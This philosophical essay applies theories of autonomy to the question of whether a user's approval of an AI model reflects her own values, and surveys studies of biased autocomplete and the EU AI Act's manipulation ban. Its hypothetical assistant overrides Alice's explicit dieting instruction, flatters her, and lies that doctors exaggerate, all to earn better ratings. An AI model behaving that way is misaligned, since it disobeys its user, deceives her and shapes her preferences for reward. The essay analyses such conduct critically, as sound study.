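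Frankfurt illustrates the view with drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the wish to abstain to win. If the craving wins, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own" (Frankfurt's phrase, quoted in course notes from Pomona College). In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) contrasts him with a willing addict, whose craving is just as irresistible but who is glad to have it. The willing addict could not have done otherwise, yet he has made the craving his own. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but does not care which of them wins.

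Dworkin's version also requires procedural independence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the two accounts share the idea that a decision deserves protection from interference when it is rooted in the person's values and commitments. We may hesitate to honour a choice that someone makes against her own better judgement, but we want to protect one that accords with her values, even if we would have chosen differently. Frankfurt's theory also allows for values that came from family or culture, which is an advantage because few preferences have no outside cause.

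The hierarchical view plausibly explains the beginning of Alice's story. By asking the assistant to refuse her later requests, she showed that she expected to crave unhealthy food and did not want the craving to decide what she ate. When the assistant supported her eating fast food anyway, it served a desire she had disowned. A thumbs-up from her that week would have reflected her craving but not her attitude to it. The view runs into difficulty later, once her attitude to the craving has changed as well.

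#### Where the endorsing stops

If Alice's craving is her own only because she endorses it through a second-order desire, we still have to explain what makes the second-order desire hers. If she must endorse it through a third-order desire, that one needs a fourth, and so on without end. If it needs no endorsement, stopping at the second order seems arbitrary, as Gary Watson objected.

Frankfurt first replied that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further endorsement is necessary. He later compared this to checking a sum, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe. Someone who has checked a sum several times can settle on an answer without checking it forever, and stopping isn't arbitrary if she has no reservations and sees no reason to go on. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) states the resulting condition,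 which is that the person must be "satisfied" with her higher-order desire, meaning she has no still higher-order aversion to it. An unhappy person can be satisfied in this technical sense if she has no reservations about what she wants.

That seems a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness. People do stop deliberating for good reasons, and Frankfurt is right that they can be mistaken whenever they stop. But in judging AI influence, how much weight an absence of reservations deserves depends on what removed them. The person doing the sum has none because the figures keep agreeing, while Alice may have none because her assistant spent months soothing them away.

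Some critics also think wholeheartedness is the wrong ideal. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that people who inherit conflicting traditions often can't avoid ambivalence, and it would be odd to say their decisions are not their own. An evaluation that scored assistants by how few reservations their users had would penalise an assistant that left someone with honest mixed feelings about a hard choice, and reward one that talked her out of them.

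Other philosophers replace the higher-order desire with a different attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* contrasts Frankfurt with Watson, who appeals to a person's judgement that an action makes sense in terms of her values, and with Michael Bratman, who appeals to her policies. Watson's proposal better explains than Frankfurt's why the attitude has authority, since values are more than desires about desires. But an assistant can change Alice's values and policies, just as it can change what she wants to want.

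#### Friedman's housewife

In Marilyn Friedman's example, a housewife wishes she did not mind washing the dishes, and the hierarchical view treats that wish as authoritative. Friedman argues that the housewife might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and gave up the wish, which her upbringing trained into her.

An assistant could cause the same inversion. Suppose it has persuaded Alice that her concern about food is a neurotic habit. She still sometimes wants to cook vegetables, but she now disapproves of that desire. Under Frankfurt's theory, the desire would count as foreign to her, though it may be all that is left of her original values.

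Friedman responded by dropping the ranking. In her integration model, desires of every order have to fit together, and the higher ones have no automatic authority. This handles the case of the housewife, whose desires conflict, but it helps less when a person's desires already fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of a Deferential Wife, who moves to a new city for her husband's career, wears what he prefers, and, when she has interests of her own, counts them as less important than his. Her desires are thoroughly integrated. As Andrea Westlund points out, she also seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference, so Frankfurt's theory would count her as autonomous.

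A defender of the hierarchical view can accept that verdict. If we refuse to count a desire as someone's own because we dislike its content, we give ourselves a licence to overrule people for their own good. Friedman later moved partway in this direction. She holds that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms she really cares about can be autonomous, though less so than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. The reply has force against anyone who would dismiss Alice's new diet simply because burgers are unhealthy, but less against someone who asks how she came to care about what she now cares about, since they can ask that without judging the diet.

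#### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a case with neither inner conflict nor objectionable content. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works extremely long hours because she has considered other ways to live and decided that philosophy matters most to her. Beth works less because she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann, and hires brainwashers who, without Beth's knowledge, erase her competing values and install Ann's. Beth wakes up with Ann's priorities, finds nothing to object to when she reflects on them, and is delighted with her progress.

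Ann and Beth now have the same desires and the same attitudes to those desires, and neither has any reservations. Most people think that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's is not, at least on the first morning. If that is right, something other than their present attitudes must make the difference.

Frankfurt denies that there is a difference. He holds that even someone whose psychology was produced by the most invasive manipulation is responsible for what she does, as long as she has the right higher-order attitudes. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, observe that theorists who ground autonomy in the person's own motives usually accept such conclusions. Talbert gives the best case for doing so. He discusses a case in which manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson. He argues that if she then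 injures someone out of malice, it is reasonable to blame her, because blame is a response to ill will and hers is real.

Talbert may well be right about blame, but whether Beth's approval carries authority is a separate question. Enoch distinguishes autonomy from responsibility, and notes that a person could be fully responsible for choosing a much less autonomous life. We can blame the murderous Beth for the injury without taking her gratitude to the brainwashers as evidence that they did her a favour. The same holds for the hard-working Beth and her dean.

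Those who think that Beth's history matters have to say which histories are bad. Bonicalzi and colleagues think this is a serious difficulty, because people choose neither their upbringing nor being brainwashed. One possible answer is that bad histories cause damage, which is how many philosophers explain the intuition about manipulated people, as Sripada reports in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* But if Beth reasons as well as Ann, testing her reasoning will not reveal any damage. John Christman's historical account depends instead on whether she would have resisted the change if she had attended to it.

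### Fitting one's commitments and having the last word

Enoch thinks that people mean two different things when they say that someone's life is her own. One is *nonalienation*, which a person has to the extent that her values or deep commitments determine what happens. The other is *sovereignty*, which she has if she has the last word on the matter. The two usually go together, but a paternalistic intervention can separate them. Stopping a weak-willed person from doing something she deeply disapproves of may bring her life closer to her commitments while denying her the last word.

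An AI assistant could do this every day. Suppose Alice had never asked for any restriction, but because she valued her health highly, her assistant quietly cancelled every burger she ordered and sent a salad instead. Her meals would fit her commitments better than before, but she would no longer decide what she ate. If she valued the results, she might still rate the assistant highly.

Enoch finds it harder to think of a clean example in the other direction. His closest one is a woman with a deep commitment to sexual modesty who, in a weak moment, initiates sex with a man. If he agrees, her sovereignty is intact, though the encounter may violate her commitments. An assistant might do something similar by waiting until Alice is tired and then offering a burger. It hides no alternatives, asks her to confirm each order, and stops as soon as she says no. She makes the final decision every time,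 but over a year her diet drifts away from what she most cares about. A log of confirmed orders would measure something close to her sovereignty but would not show this drift.

In the published example, the assistant at first failed Alice on both counts by overriding her request and supporting meals that conflicted with one of her commitments. Later, if her commitments have shifted, the burgers may suit them, and she may be free to order something else whenever she likes. Someone who assessed only the later months could then conclude that the assistant respected both her sovereignty and her commitments. Enoch would not consider that assessment sufficient, because for him, unlike Christman, nonalienation isn't a matter of whether the person feels alienated, and not every deep commitment counts.

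### When Alice endorses the change at every level

Suppose Alice meets every condition of the hierarchical view. She wants the burgers and wants to be the sort of person who enjoys them without fuss. She is glad to have stopped worrying, thinks her old diet rested on a mistaken idea of how to live, and has no reservations about any of this. She can order a salad whenever she likes. When an evaluator asks why she approves of the assistant, she answers readily and with conviction.

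Alice could have come to her present view of the diet in more than one way. The assistant may have truthfully told her that her tests had been normal for a year, and she then thought about how much of her life the diet was taking up. Or it may have told her night after night that doctors exaggerate, and brought up her loneliness whenever she mentioned vegetables, until the subject became unpleasant and she dropped it. In the first case, her approval rests on reasons she would recognise as her own. In the second, it is AI-produced approval, and although she may sincerely offer the same reasons, they are not what changed her mind.

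If the two women's present attitudes match completely, as Ann's and Beth's do, an evaluator who looks only at those attitudes must give both assistants the same mark, however many levels the questionnaire covers. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "snapshot" for properties of this kind, which an object has regardless of how it came to have them, and gives weight and shape as examples. A perfect forgery of a banknote has the same weight and shape as a real one but was printed somewhere else.

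Frankfurt could reply that both women endorse the change, since both have made it their own. But even on his view, their approval has different explanations, and the evaluator still doesn't know which explanation applies to which woman. If we used his view to grade assistants, one that manipulated Alice so thoroughly that she welcomed the result at every level would get full marks, while a clumsier one would lose marks for leaving her with some doubts or a craving she disapproved of. Developers who trained assistants on these grades would be selecting for thorough manipulation.

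The evaluator should still consider what Alice thinks now. If she had mixed feelings, the conflict would be worth investigating, but Friedman's example is a reason not to assume that her higher-order attitude was right. Her explanations might also contain traces of her earlier views. In Wu's experiment, about a third of the justifications for swapped responses described the response that the person had originally chosen. But the coders could recognise those traces only because they had a record of the original choice. For Alice, the nearest equivalent is a record of her first request to the assistant and what it did afterwards.

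## Procedural independence, or how the approval was formed

Ann and Beth share every present attitude, so the difference between them lies in how they came to have those attitudes. Gerald Dworkin's theory of autonomy allows for this because it requires procedural independence as well as endorsement. Procedural independence means that nothing has influenced the person's reflection in a way that subverts it.

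Dworkin allowed for some influence on reflection. In a passage that Colburn quotes, he separates influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that "promote and improve them". His examples of the subversive kind are hypnotic suggestion, subliminal influence and "manipulative coercive persuasion". He admitted he had no general account of the difference, but thought any such account must draw the line "in a non ad hoc fashion".

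A bare list is little help with new kinds of influence. Dworkin's 1988 list doesn't include software that finishes your sentences or a chatbot that remembers what upset you last week. To decide whether either belongs there, we need to know why hypnosis does. Enoch also wants a reason behind the list, and he doubts that anyone can define items such as coercion and manipulation without making moral judgements. A robber who demands money coerces his victim, but a shopkeeper who withholds bread until you pay does not, and the obvious difference is that the shopkeeper is entitled to withhold it.

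Colburn, Enoch and the AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann each propose a way to tell genuine endorsement from adaptive preference. Their proposals sometimes lead to different conclusions about Alice's assistant.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

For Colburn, a person is autonomous if she decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. Influence on her commitments is covert when the explanation for them is necessarily hidden from her, meaning that it "would not be the explanation for their commitment if it weren't hidden". He argues that a person under covert influence isn't deciding for herself, because her own account of why she values something plays no part in the true explanation. A harpist may say he practises because playing well is worthwhile, and anyone else explaining his practice would normally give the same reason. But if a brainwashed woman says she joined a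 cult because she saw the light, someone else explaining why she joined would not take that at face value.

Hunger shows why the explanation has to be *necessarily* hidden. A woman who wants lunch because her blood sugar has fallen is probably not thinking about her blood sugar. If someone tells her about it, she is still hungry for the same reason, so her hunger didn't depend on her not knowing the cause.

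Colburn contrasts this with a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience wants ice cream in the interval. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. Telling them about the adverts may not remove the desire, but it changes how they explain it. They either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or disown the desire and are left with a craving. Crisp thinks that ordinary advertising often works similarly. A customer believes she buys Pongo Peach cosmetics to look good, when in fact the adverts have linked the brand to her unconscious desire for adventure. She would laugh at an advert that openly told adventurous people to buy this make-up.

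Flattery from an AI could be covert or not. Suppose Alice's assistant tells her every Friday that ordering a burger shows how well she understands her own body. If she takes this as an informed opinion and trusts her own judgement about food because of it, the influence is covert, since she couldn't keep treating the praise as evidence if she knew that the assistant would praise whatever kept her happy. But she might know that it flatters her, enjoy the flattery, and order burgers partly to hear it. In that case the influence isn't covert, because it doesn't depend on being hidden from her. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, so an evaluator would have to find out how Alice took the praise.

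Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient. It probably isn't, because an assistant could openly suggest burgers thirty times a day until Alice gave in, and her choice would not be independent.

### Influence that wrongs the person

Enoch's criterion is moral. He argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions, meaning ones that violate the person's own rights, shaped it. The fox's contempt for the grapes passes this test, because nobody wronged him by growing them on a high vine. Enoch then imagines that the fox was entitled to some grapes within easy reach, and that Aesop took them away because he needed the story. If the fox stopped wanting the grapes as a result, his new preference would fail. The criterion doesn't depend on whether the new preference is good. If someone used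 unjust means to replace your bad preferences with better ones, you would still be less than fully autonomous in holding them.

The injustice has to cause the preference in the right way. Enoch describes someone whom a kidnapper holds for years in a room with little but a piano. The prisoner comes to love playing and still loves it after release. The kidnapping was a terrible injustice and part of the preference's history, but it seems incidental to the love of the piano, which may be fully autonomous. Enoch admits he can't say precisely what makes a causal link the right kind, and relies on us to recognise the odd cases when we see them.

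He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it contributed to forming the preference. If an injustice and an innocent cause both produced a preference, and either would have been enough alone, he thinks the preference may still be autonomous. This could matter for Alice if she was already so tired of dieting that she would have given up without the assistant's help.

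Alice was plausibly wronged. She gave the assistant an explicit instruction and relied on it to comply, and it didn't, though it may be more natural to blame the developers than the software. But if the assistant's disobedience only meant she was served burgers, and she then discovered how much she liked them, the wrong may be as incidental to her taste as the kidnapping was to the prisoner's in the piano case. If the assistant lied about her health and she changed her mind because of the lie, the wrong produced the preference.

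Applying this criterion requires some view of what AI companies owe their users. Enoch replies to a similar worry that we can often rely on clear cases of injustice without a complete theory, and lying to someone about her health is such a case. It is less clear whether a company wrongs its users by training an assistant to comfort them whenever comfort earns a better rating. Enoch offers the criterion as only a partial account, since a preference can also lack autonomy because it rests on a false belief or the person disowns it. He also thinks a person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its history and endorsing it anyway.

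### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann judges a change of values by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She calls a change legitimate or illegitimate on this basis, whatever one thinks of the new values. To separate the legitimacy of the change from the merit of the values, she describes three people who all end up with the same harmless enthusiasm.

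Daniel finds jazz boring and falls asleep during a concert, but he suspects that he is missing something. He could give up at any time, but he spends weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like his for listening *proleptic*, meaning that they rest on a partial grasp of a value the person can't yet see clearly.

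Elsa joins a cult that uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs to make its members love jazz. She may go to the first meetings freely, but after that the cult's methods exploit her psychology and leave her with little control over what is happening to her.

Ammann considers the case of Finley, who had no particular view of jazz until a recommender system started showing videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley was obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Nobody used force or drugs, but Finley was not looking for anything, the company's commercial interests probably influenced the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to stop and reflect. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and concedes that self-direction doesn't settle everything.

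Everyday use of an AI assistant looks more like Finley's case than Elsa's. People seldom ask an assistant to change their values, but they can usually close the app. Someone can also freely choose a process that can't be interrupted once it begins. Ammann accepts that requiring a way to turn back would rule out some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button. She thinks the requirement is still justified because abandoning it risks much worse outcomes.

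Alice did try to direct what happened to her, and the assistant worked against her instructions. It is less clear whether she could have stopped it. She was always free to order a salad, but she had to notice the influence before she could stop it, and someone whose worries are fading has little reason to ask why. Ammann's account still counts against the assistant, even though the published example doesn't explain how the assistant soothed her. Colburn would need to know whether the soothing depended on concealment, and Enoch would need to know whether the wrong done to her changed her mind.

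Diana is harder to classify. She didn't want her AI trainer's nudges when they began. If she could easily have stopped them, her case is close to Finley's. If the trainer kept nudging after she told it to stop, she had no control over the change while it was happening, and her later gratitude doesn't alter that.

### Opinions written with biased autocomplete

Experiments on writing assistants show that people can read every word of an AI's suggestions and still not notice that the suggestions influenced them. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who had an assistant biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that answer as those who wrote without AI. They were also significantly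 more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

In March 2026, a team including Mor Naaman of Cornell University published two larger experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in the *Science Advances* paper *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote unaided, while others received autocomplete suggestions from an AI that the researchers had set up to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants then rated their own position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes).

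People who had written with the biased AI ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who had not, about an eighth of the scale's range. This was true even of those who accepted none of its suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Showing people the suggestions as ordinary text had a weaker effect, so the arguments can't account for all the influence. Warning participants about the bias, either before they wrote or in a debriefing afterwards, did not reduce the effect.

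The average shift doesn't show whether many people moved a little or a few moved a lot, and a survey taken after the task doesn't show how long the new opinions last.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation of how this influence works. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with an assistant slanted for or against it. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an older language model. Straight afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session and described what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's earlier experiment.

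Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what to say. One participant recalled, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People began judging whether they agreed with what was on the screen instead of searching their memories for something to say, and many accepted anything that didn't contradict them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Writers then added examples from their own lives to ideas that the AI had introduced. Some who disagreed with a suggestion rebutted it, so they still wrote about the topic the AI had raised.

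The logs fit this account. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5 per cent faster, which suggests that much of the time they saved on typing went into evaluating suggestions. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

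The writers nevertheless felt in control, because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said they hadn't been influenced, since they had turned some suggestions down. Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers could not choose which ideas the AI showed them. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common this experience is, and three of these participants found the assistant mainly an intrusion. The study also provides more evidence about which topics people wrote about than about why their opinions changed. But it could explain why people in the *Science Advances* experiments moved towards the AI's position without accepting any of its text, since they may still have spent much of the task thinking about its ideas.

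### Whether influence is still covert after a warning

If the influence in these experiments worked only because people didn't know about it, a warning should have weakened it. The warnings didn't, but whether this shows that the influence was not covert in Colburn's sense depends on what the warned participants understood.

They may have believed that the assistant was biased without believing that it had affected *them*. Someone warned about the assistant can't tell from the warning which of her opinions came from it, just as you can't tell from a sign saying that the cinema uses subliminal adverts why you want an ice cream. If she doesn't realise that the assistant affected her, she still doesn't know the true explanation of her opinion, and the influence may still be covert.

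A warned participant might instead have reconsidered the point about the Eighth Amendment and decided it was a good one. She would then hold her opinion for a reason she recognises, and knowing where the reason came from doesn't make it a bad one. Her opinion might still be one-sided, because the assistant didn't offer her the best arguments for the death penalty.

Some people may also have accepted that the AI had swayed them, seen no good reason for their new opinion, and found that it stayed with them anyway. Their opinion would be like the leftover craving for ice cream. The influence behind it would no longer be covert, but the opinion would hardly be independent. A rating from 1 to 5 can't separate these three groups, so an evaluator who found that a warning had no effect would still need to ask people why they hold the view.

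Warnings may work better when the AI argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they perceive it as politically biased. People in the group that received the stronger treatment were also about a third of a standard deviation less likely to call the chatbot persuasive. One plausible reason for the contrast is that someone debating a chatbot can treat its claims as an opponent's, whereas autocomplete puts the claims into the user's own essay.

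### A legal test of process

The European Union's AI Act includes a ban that resembles Dworkin's condition. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, which adds that the European Commission's guidance on it is not binding. That guidance, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, divides the ban into four conditions. All four must hold, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm.

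The first condition is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Any commercial assistant meets this.

The system must also use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The Commission describes subliminal techniques as inherently covert, and its examples include drawing a user's attention to some content so that they miss other content. But the ban is broader than Colburn's criterion, because it also covers influence that people notice but can't control or resist. No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they exploit reinforcement learning from human feedback, much like Alice's assistant. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

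Next, the technique must aim at or result in a material distortion of someone's behaviour, meaning that it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Showing that she would have decided differently requires a no-AI baseline, or at least a comparison with how she would have decided had the system not used the technique. The Commission says that to make an informed decision, a person needs to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might affect her behaviour. Most participants in the autocomplete experiments did not understand how the AI might affect theirs. Regulators will usually consider the effect on an average member of the group concerned, but they can look at a particular individual if the manipulation is personalised.

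Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends partly on how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the person is. This condition concerns the outcome rather than the process.

The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that is meant to support healthy living but exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads them into unhealthy habits or dangerous exercise. If some users can be expected to follow its advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, the ban applies even if the provider did not intend that harm. Alice's assistant could be banned on the same grounds if it deceived her and the fast food is likely to seriously damage her health. If it told her the same lies but she stayed well, the ban probably would not apply, although her approval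 would be no more independent. Ignoring her request is not by itself a prohibited technique.

The Commission also excludes "lawful persuasion" from the ban. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, common commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Pongo Peach's adverts would probably be legal, even if Crisp is right about how they work. An assistant can therefore comply with Article 5(1)(a) and still produce approval that fails the test of procedural independence.

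### If every attitude has outside causes

Dworkin never required an absence of influence for procedural independence, and Colburn calls that version of the requirement a straw man. Dworkin's view therefore isn't undermined if, as some critics will object, nobody forms an attitude without influence. Alice's wish to eat well had causes too, perhaps including her doctors, her parents and magazines that made her ashamed of her body.

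The objection is stronger if it concerns *bad* influences. If Crisp is right about advertising, covert influence is part of ordinary life, and on a demanding theory of justice, injustice has shaped a great many preferences. Enoch accepts that many of our preferences may then not be fully autonomous, which he calls "a sad thought, perhaps, but not an implausible one".

An evaluator can accept it too, but should then apply the test to both the preference the AI displaced and the one it produced. If shame drove Alice's diet, and an assistant openly helped her see that, she may have become more independent by giving up the diet. An evaluator who investigated only the origins of her new preference would be biased in favour of whatever she wanted before. The evaluator need only ask whether the AI made the way she formed her views better or worse than it would otherwise have been, not whether she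 was free of all influence.

### When an honest argument is overwhelming

A harder objection is that an AI might pass every version of the test and still overpower someone's judgement. Suppose Alice's assistant tells her that it thinks she should give up her diet and that it will try to convince her. It states only truths, makes no appeal to her loneliness, and stops whenever she asks. But it knows far more about nutrition than she does and answers every objection before she finishes typing it, and after an hour she agrees.

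The assistant has hidden nothing, so the influence isn't covert. It is hard to see an injustice in telling her the truth when she asked for it, and she could have ended the conversation at any point. The European Commission would presumably class this influence as lawful persuasion. Yet if the assistant could have argued just as successfully for a stricter diet, her agreement mostly reflects which side it argued.

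Patients are often in this position with doctors, and we don't usually say that a patient who follows good advice has lost her independence. But a patient can usually get a second opinion from a doctor of similar ability, and we have some grounds for thinking that doctors recommend treatments because they work. Alice has no such grounds if training on user ratings determined which side the assistant argued, even if every sentence was honest.

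Dworkin's wording suggests another reply, since he cares whether an influence subverts or improves a person's ability to reflect. An hour of argument might leave Alice better able to think about her diet, or it might teach her that there is no point in thinking about it without the assistant. The second outcome would count as subversion even if every argument was sound. To tell the two outcomes apart, an evaluator would have to look beyond the transcript and find out how well she reasons about food without the assistant.

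The evaluator should also investigate why the assistant argued for that side. One way would be to instruct two copies of it to argue for opposite conclusions with similar users. If both copies usually persuaded their users, the users' agreement would be poor evidence for either conclusion, even though nobody had deceived them.

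## Counterfactual reflection, or whether approval would survive knowledge of its origin

An evaluator may find that honest argument and manipulation both helped change Alice's mind, but be unable to tell which did more. The evaluator can then let Alice judge the history herself by telling her what the assistant did, giving her time to think, and seeing whether she still approves. The philosopher John Christman built a theory of autonomy on a hypothetical version of this procedure. On his account, an influence counts against a person's autonomy if she would reject its result once she knew how it came about, so the theory doesn't have to begin with a list of forbidden influences.

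### Christman's two versions

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, applied the test to desires using three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person didn't resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection must be at least minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

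Christman revised the test in a 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) reproduces the new version, which has five conditions and concerns a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". It would therefore apply to how much Alice cares about her health, but not to her taste for a particular burger. The two competence conditions require that she be able to act effectively on the value and reflect on it critically. The other three describe a thought experiment in which she reflects on the value at length, in a variety of circumstances, with an adequate description of how she came to hold it. She must not be alienated from the value, and nothing that distorts reflection may constrain her thinking.

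Being alienated from a value is worse than having mixed feelings about it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, an essay he wrote between the two versions, Christman describes an alienated person as someone who feels bad about a trait, feels constricted by it as if by an outside force, and wants to be rid of it. The 2009 version adds a judgement that the trait has no place in any acceptable story of her life. In the essay, Christman imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, and who has suppressed the memory. If she would disown her devotion on finding this out, her autonomy is in doubt. But a person can think her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out. The test is her attitude to the trait in light of its history, and she may dislike the history itself.

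The two versions can give different results for Alice. Carroll and colleagues say that, at the start, she would have found the influence manipulative. If she had noticed it then, she would presumably have resisted, so she fails the 1991 test. The 2009 test depends on whether she would repudiate her present attitude on looking back. She might say that the assistant should never have ignored her, but that she has not been this relaxed about food in years, in which case she passes.

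Quante thinks the newer test is too easy to pass. Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of *deep* alienation, and only the deep kind clearly rules out autonomy. Many people fall between deep alienation and wholehearted endorsement, and Quante finds no criterion in Christman for sorting them. Alice, for example, might be sorry about what happened to her without being in crisis over it. The test can also be too hard to pass. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that theories based on endorsement or non-alienation struggle with "authentic alienation", in which a person is at odds with something that really is her own. For example, a person may be embarrassed all her life by an ambition that nobody gave her.

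### What a reflection test has to fix

Christman argues that the ability to reflect isn't enough for autonomy. If a person could examine her desires but never does, she isn't autonomous with respect to any she would reject if she did. So an evaluator has to estimate what Alice *would* think, which depends on who does the reflecting, what they know, what state they are in, who helps them, and how long they have. Suppose the assistant calmed her most evenings by telling her that doctors exaggerate the dangers of fast food. It had no evidence for this, but users it had calmed tended to rate it well.

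Alice may not mind now when she learns how the assistant influenced her, but she would have been furious at the time she set it up. An evaluator who can't question her at either time might ask what a sensible patient would think, and a sensible patient would probably object. Quante points out a difficulty with all such substitutions. If we imagine Alice reflecting with her own psychology, and the assistant has changed that psychology, she may not feel alienated even where alienation would be appropriate. If we use general assumptions about people instead, the verdict is no longer about Alice in particular.

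The "adequate description" of the history also needs to be specified. "The assistant supported you through a difficult year" and "the assistant disregarded your instructions because comforting you earned it better ratings" could describe the same events, and Alice is more likely to object after hearing the second. She might also care what would have happened without the AI. If her three previous diets had each lasted a month, she may conclude that the assistant changed little. If a doctor shows her that fast food is harming her, she may give up burgers just because of that, whatever she thinks of the assistant. An evaluator should find out what she thinks of the history before correcting her beliefs about food, or he won't know which of the two changed her mind.

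Alice's state of mind can sway her verdict either way. She may see nothing wrong when she is tired on a Friday evening with a burger in front of her, yet blame the assistant for everything the morning after a worrying test result. Christman excludes reflection under drugs, intimidation, or an education that left someone hardly able to raise questions, but tiredness and fright are too ordinary to exclude. Calm reflection can also go wrong. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin while still married to someone else. When Jude reflects on his feelings, his sense of duty leads him to describe them as a relative's friendly concern. If shame about her body drove Alice's diet, careful reflection might bring back the shame and lead her to disown a pleasure that was her own.

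Few people think through something like this alone, and the people they talk to can affect the outcome without lying. A dietitian would probably ask about the months when Alice stopped considering her options, while a friend who shares the Friday burgers might tell her not to be so hard on herself.

The timing of reflection matters because reflecting on a commitment can change it. An hour after learning that the assistant misled her, Alice may reject both the assistant and everything it recommended. A month later, she may have separated her anger at the assistant from her view of the food. She may also have talked herself out of her objections, since people tend to accept whatever fits their existing picture of themselves, a point Christman draws from research on cognitive dissonance. He compares the disruptive effect of reflection to that of a woman announcing at breakfast that she has been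 reconsidering her marriage. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, and a person who questions her own commitments can unsettle herself in the same way.

Christman's requirement that the verdict hold over a variety of conditions helps keep a passing mood from deciding it. If Alice objects only when she is frightened, her objection is weak evidence against her approval. But the requirement leaves open which conditions to include and what to conclude if she approves in half of them. An evaluator should at least settle both in advance, because anyone free to choose afterwards could get nearly any verdict.

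Quante proposes instead that we presume people to be autonomous and investigate only when there is a specific reason for doubt. This suits an evaluator, who can't put every user through weeks of reflection. In Alice's case there is such a reason, since the assistant went against an explicit request and her opinion then changed in the assistant's favour.

### Someone who is glad to have been manipulated

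Suppose an evaluator gets all of this right. He shows Alice the record, including the baseless claims about doctors and the ratings that encouraged them. She reads it over several weeks, with a patient friend and no assistant, and says she is grateful because it took those lies to free her from a miserable preoccupation.

That answer should be accepted for some people. Christman argues in a note to *Autonomy and Personal History* that, for any process someone claims must destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants it to form her choices. A smoker who asks a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her may be such a person.

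Alice didn't ask for the lies, and her gratitude might be another product of the same influence. Christman recognises this problem when he criticises a similar theory by the philosopher Robert Young, because conditioning could be so strong that people keep identifying with their desires even after learning where they came from. He also observes that someone could manipulate a person's entire life coherently, so checking that Alice's attitudes fit together wouldn't rule out manipulation.

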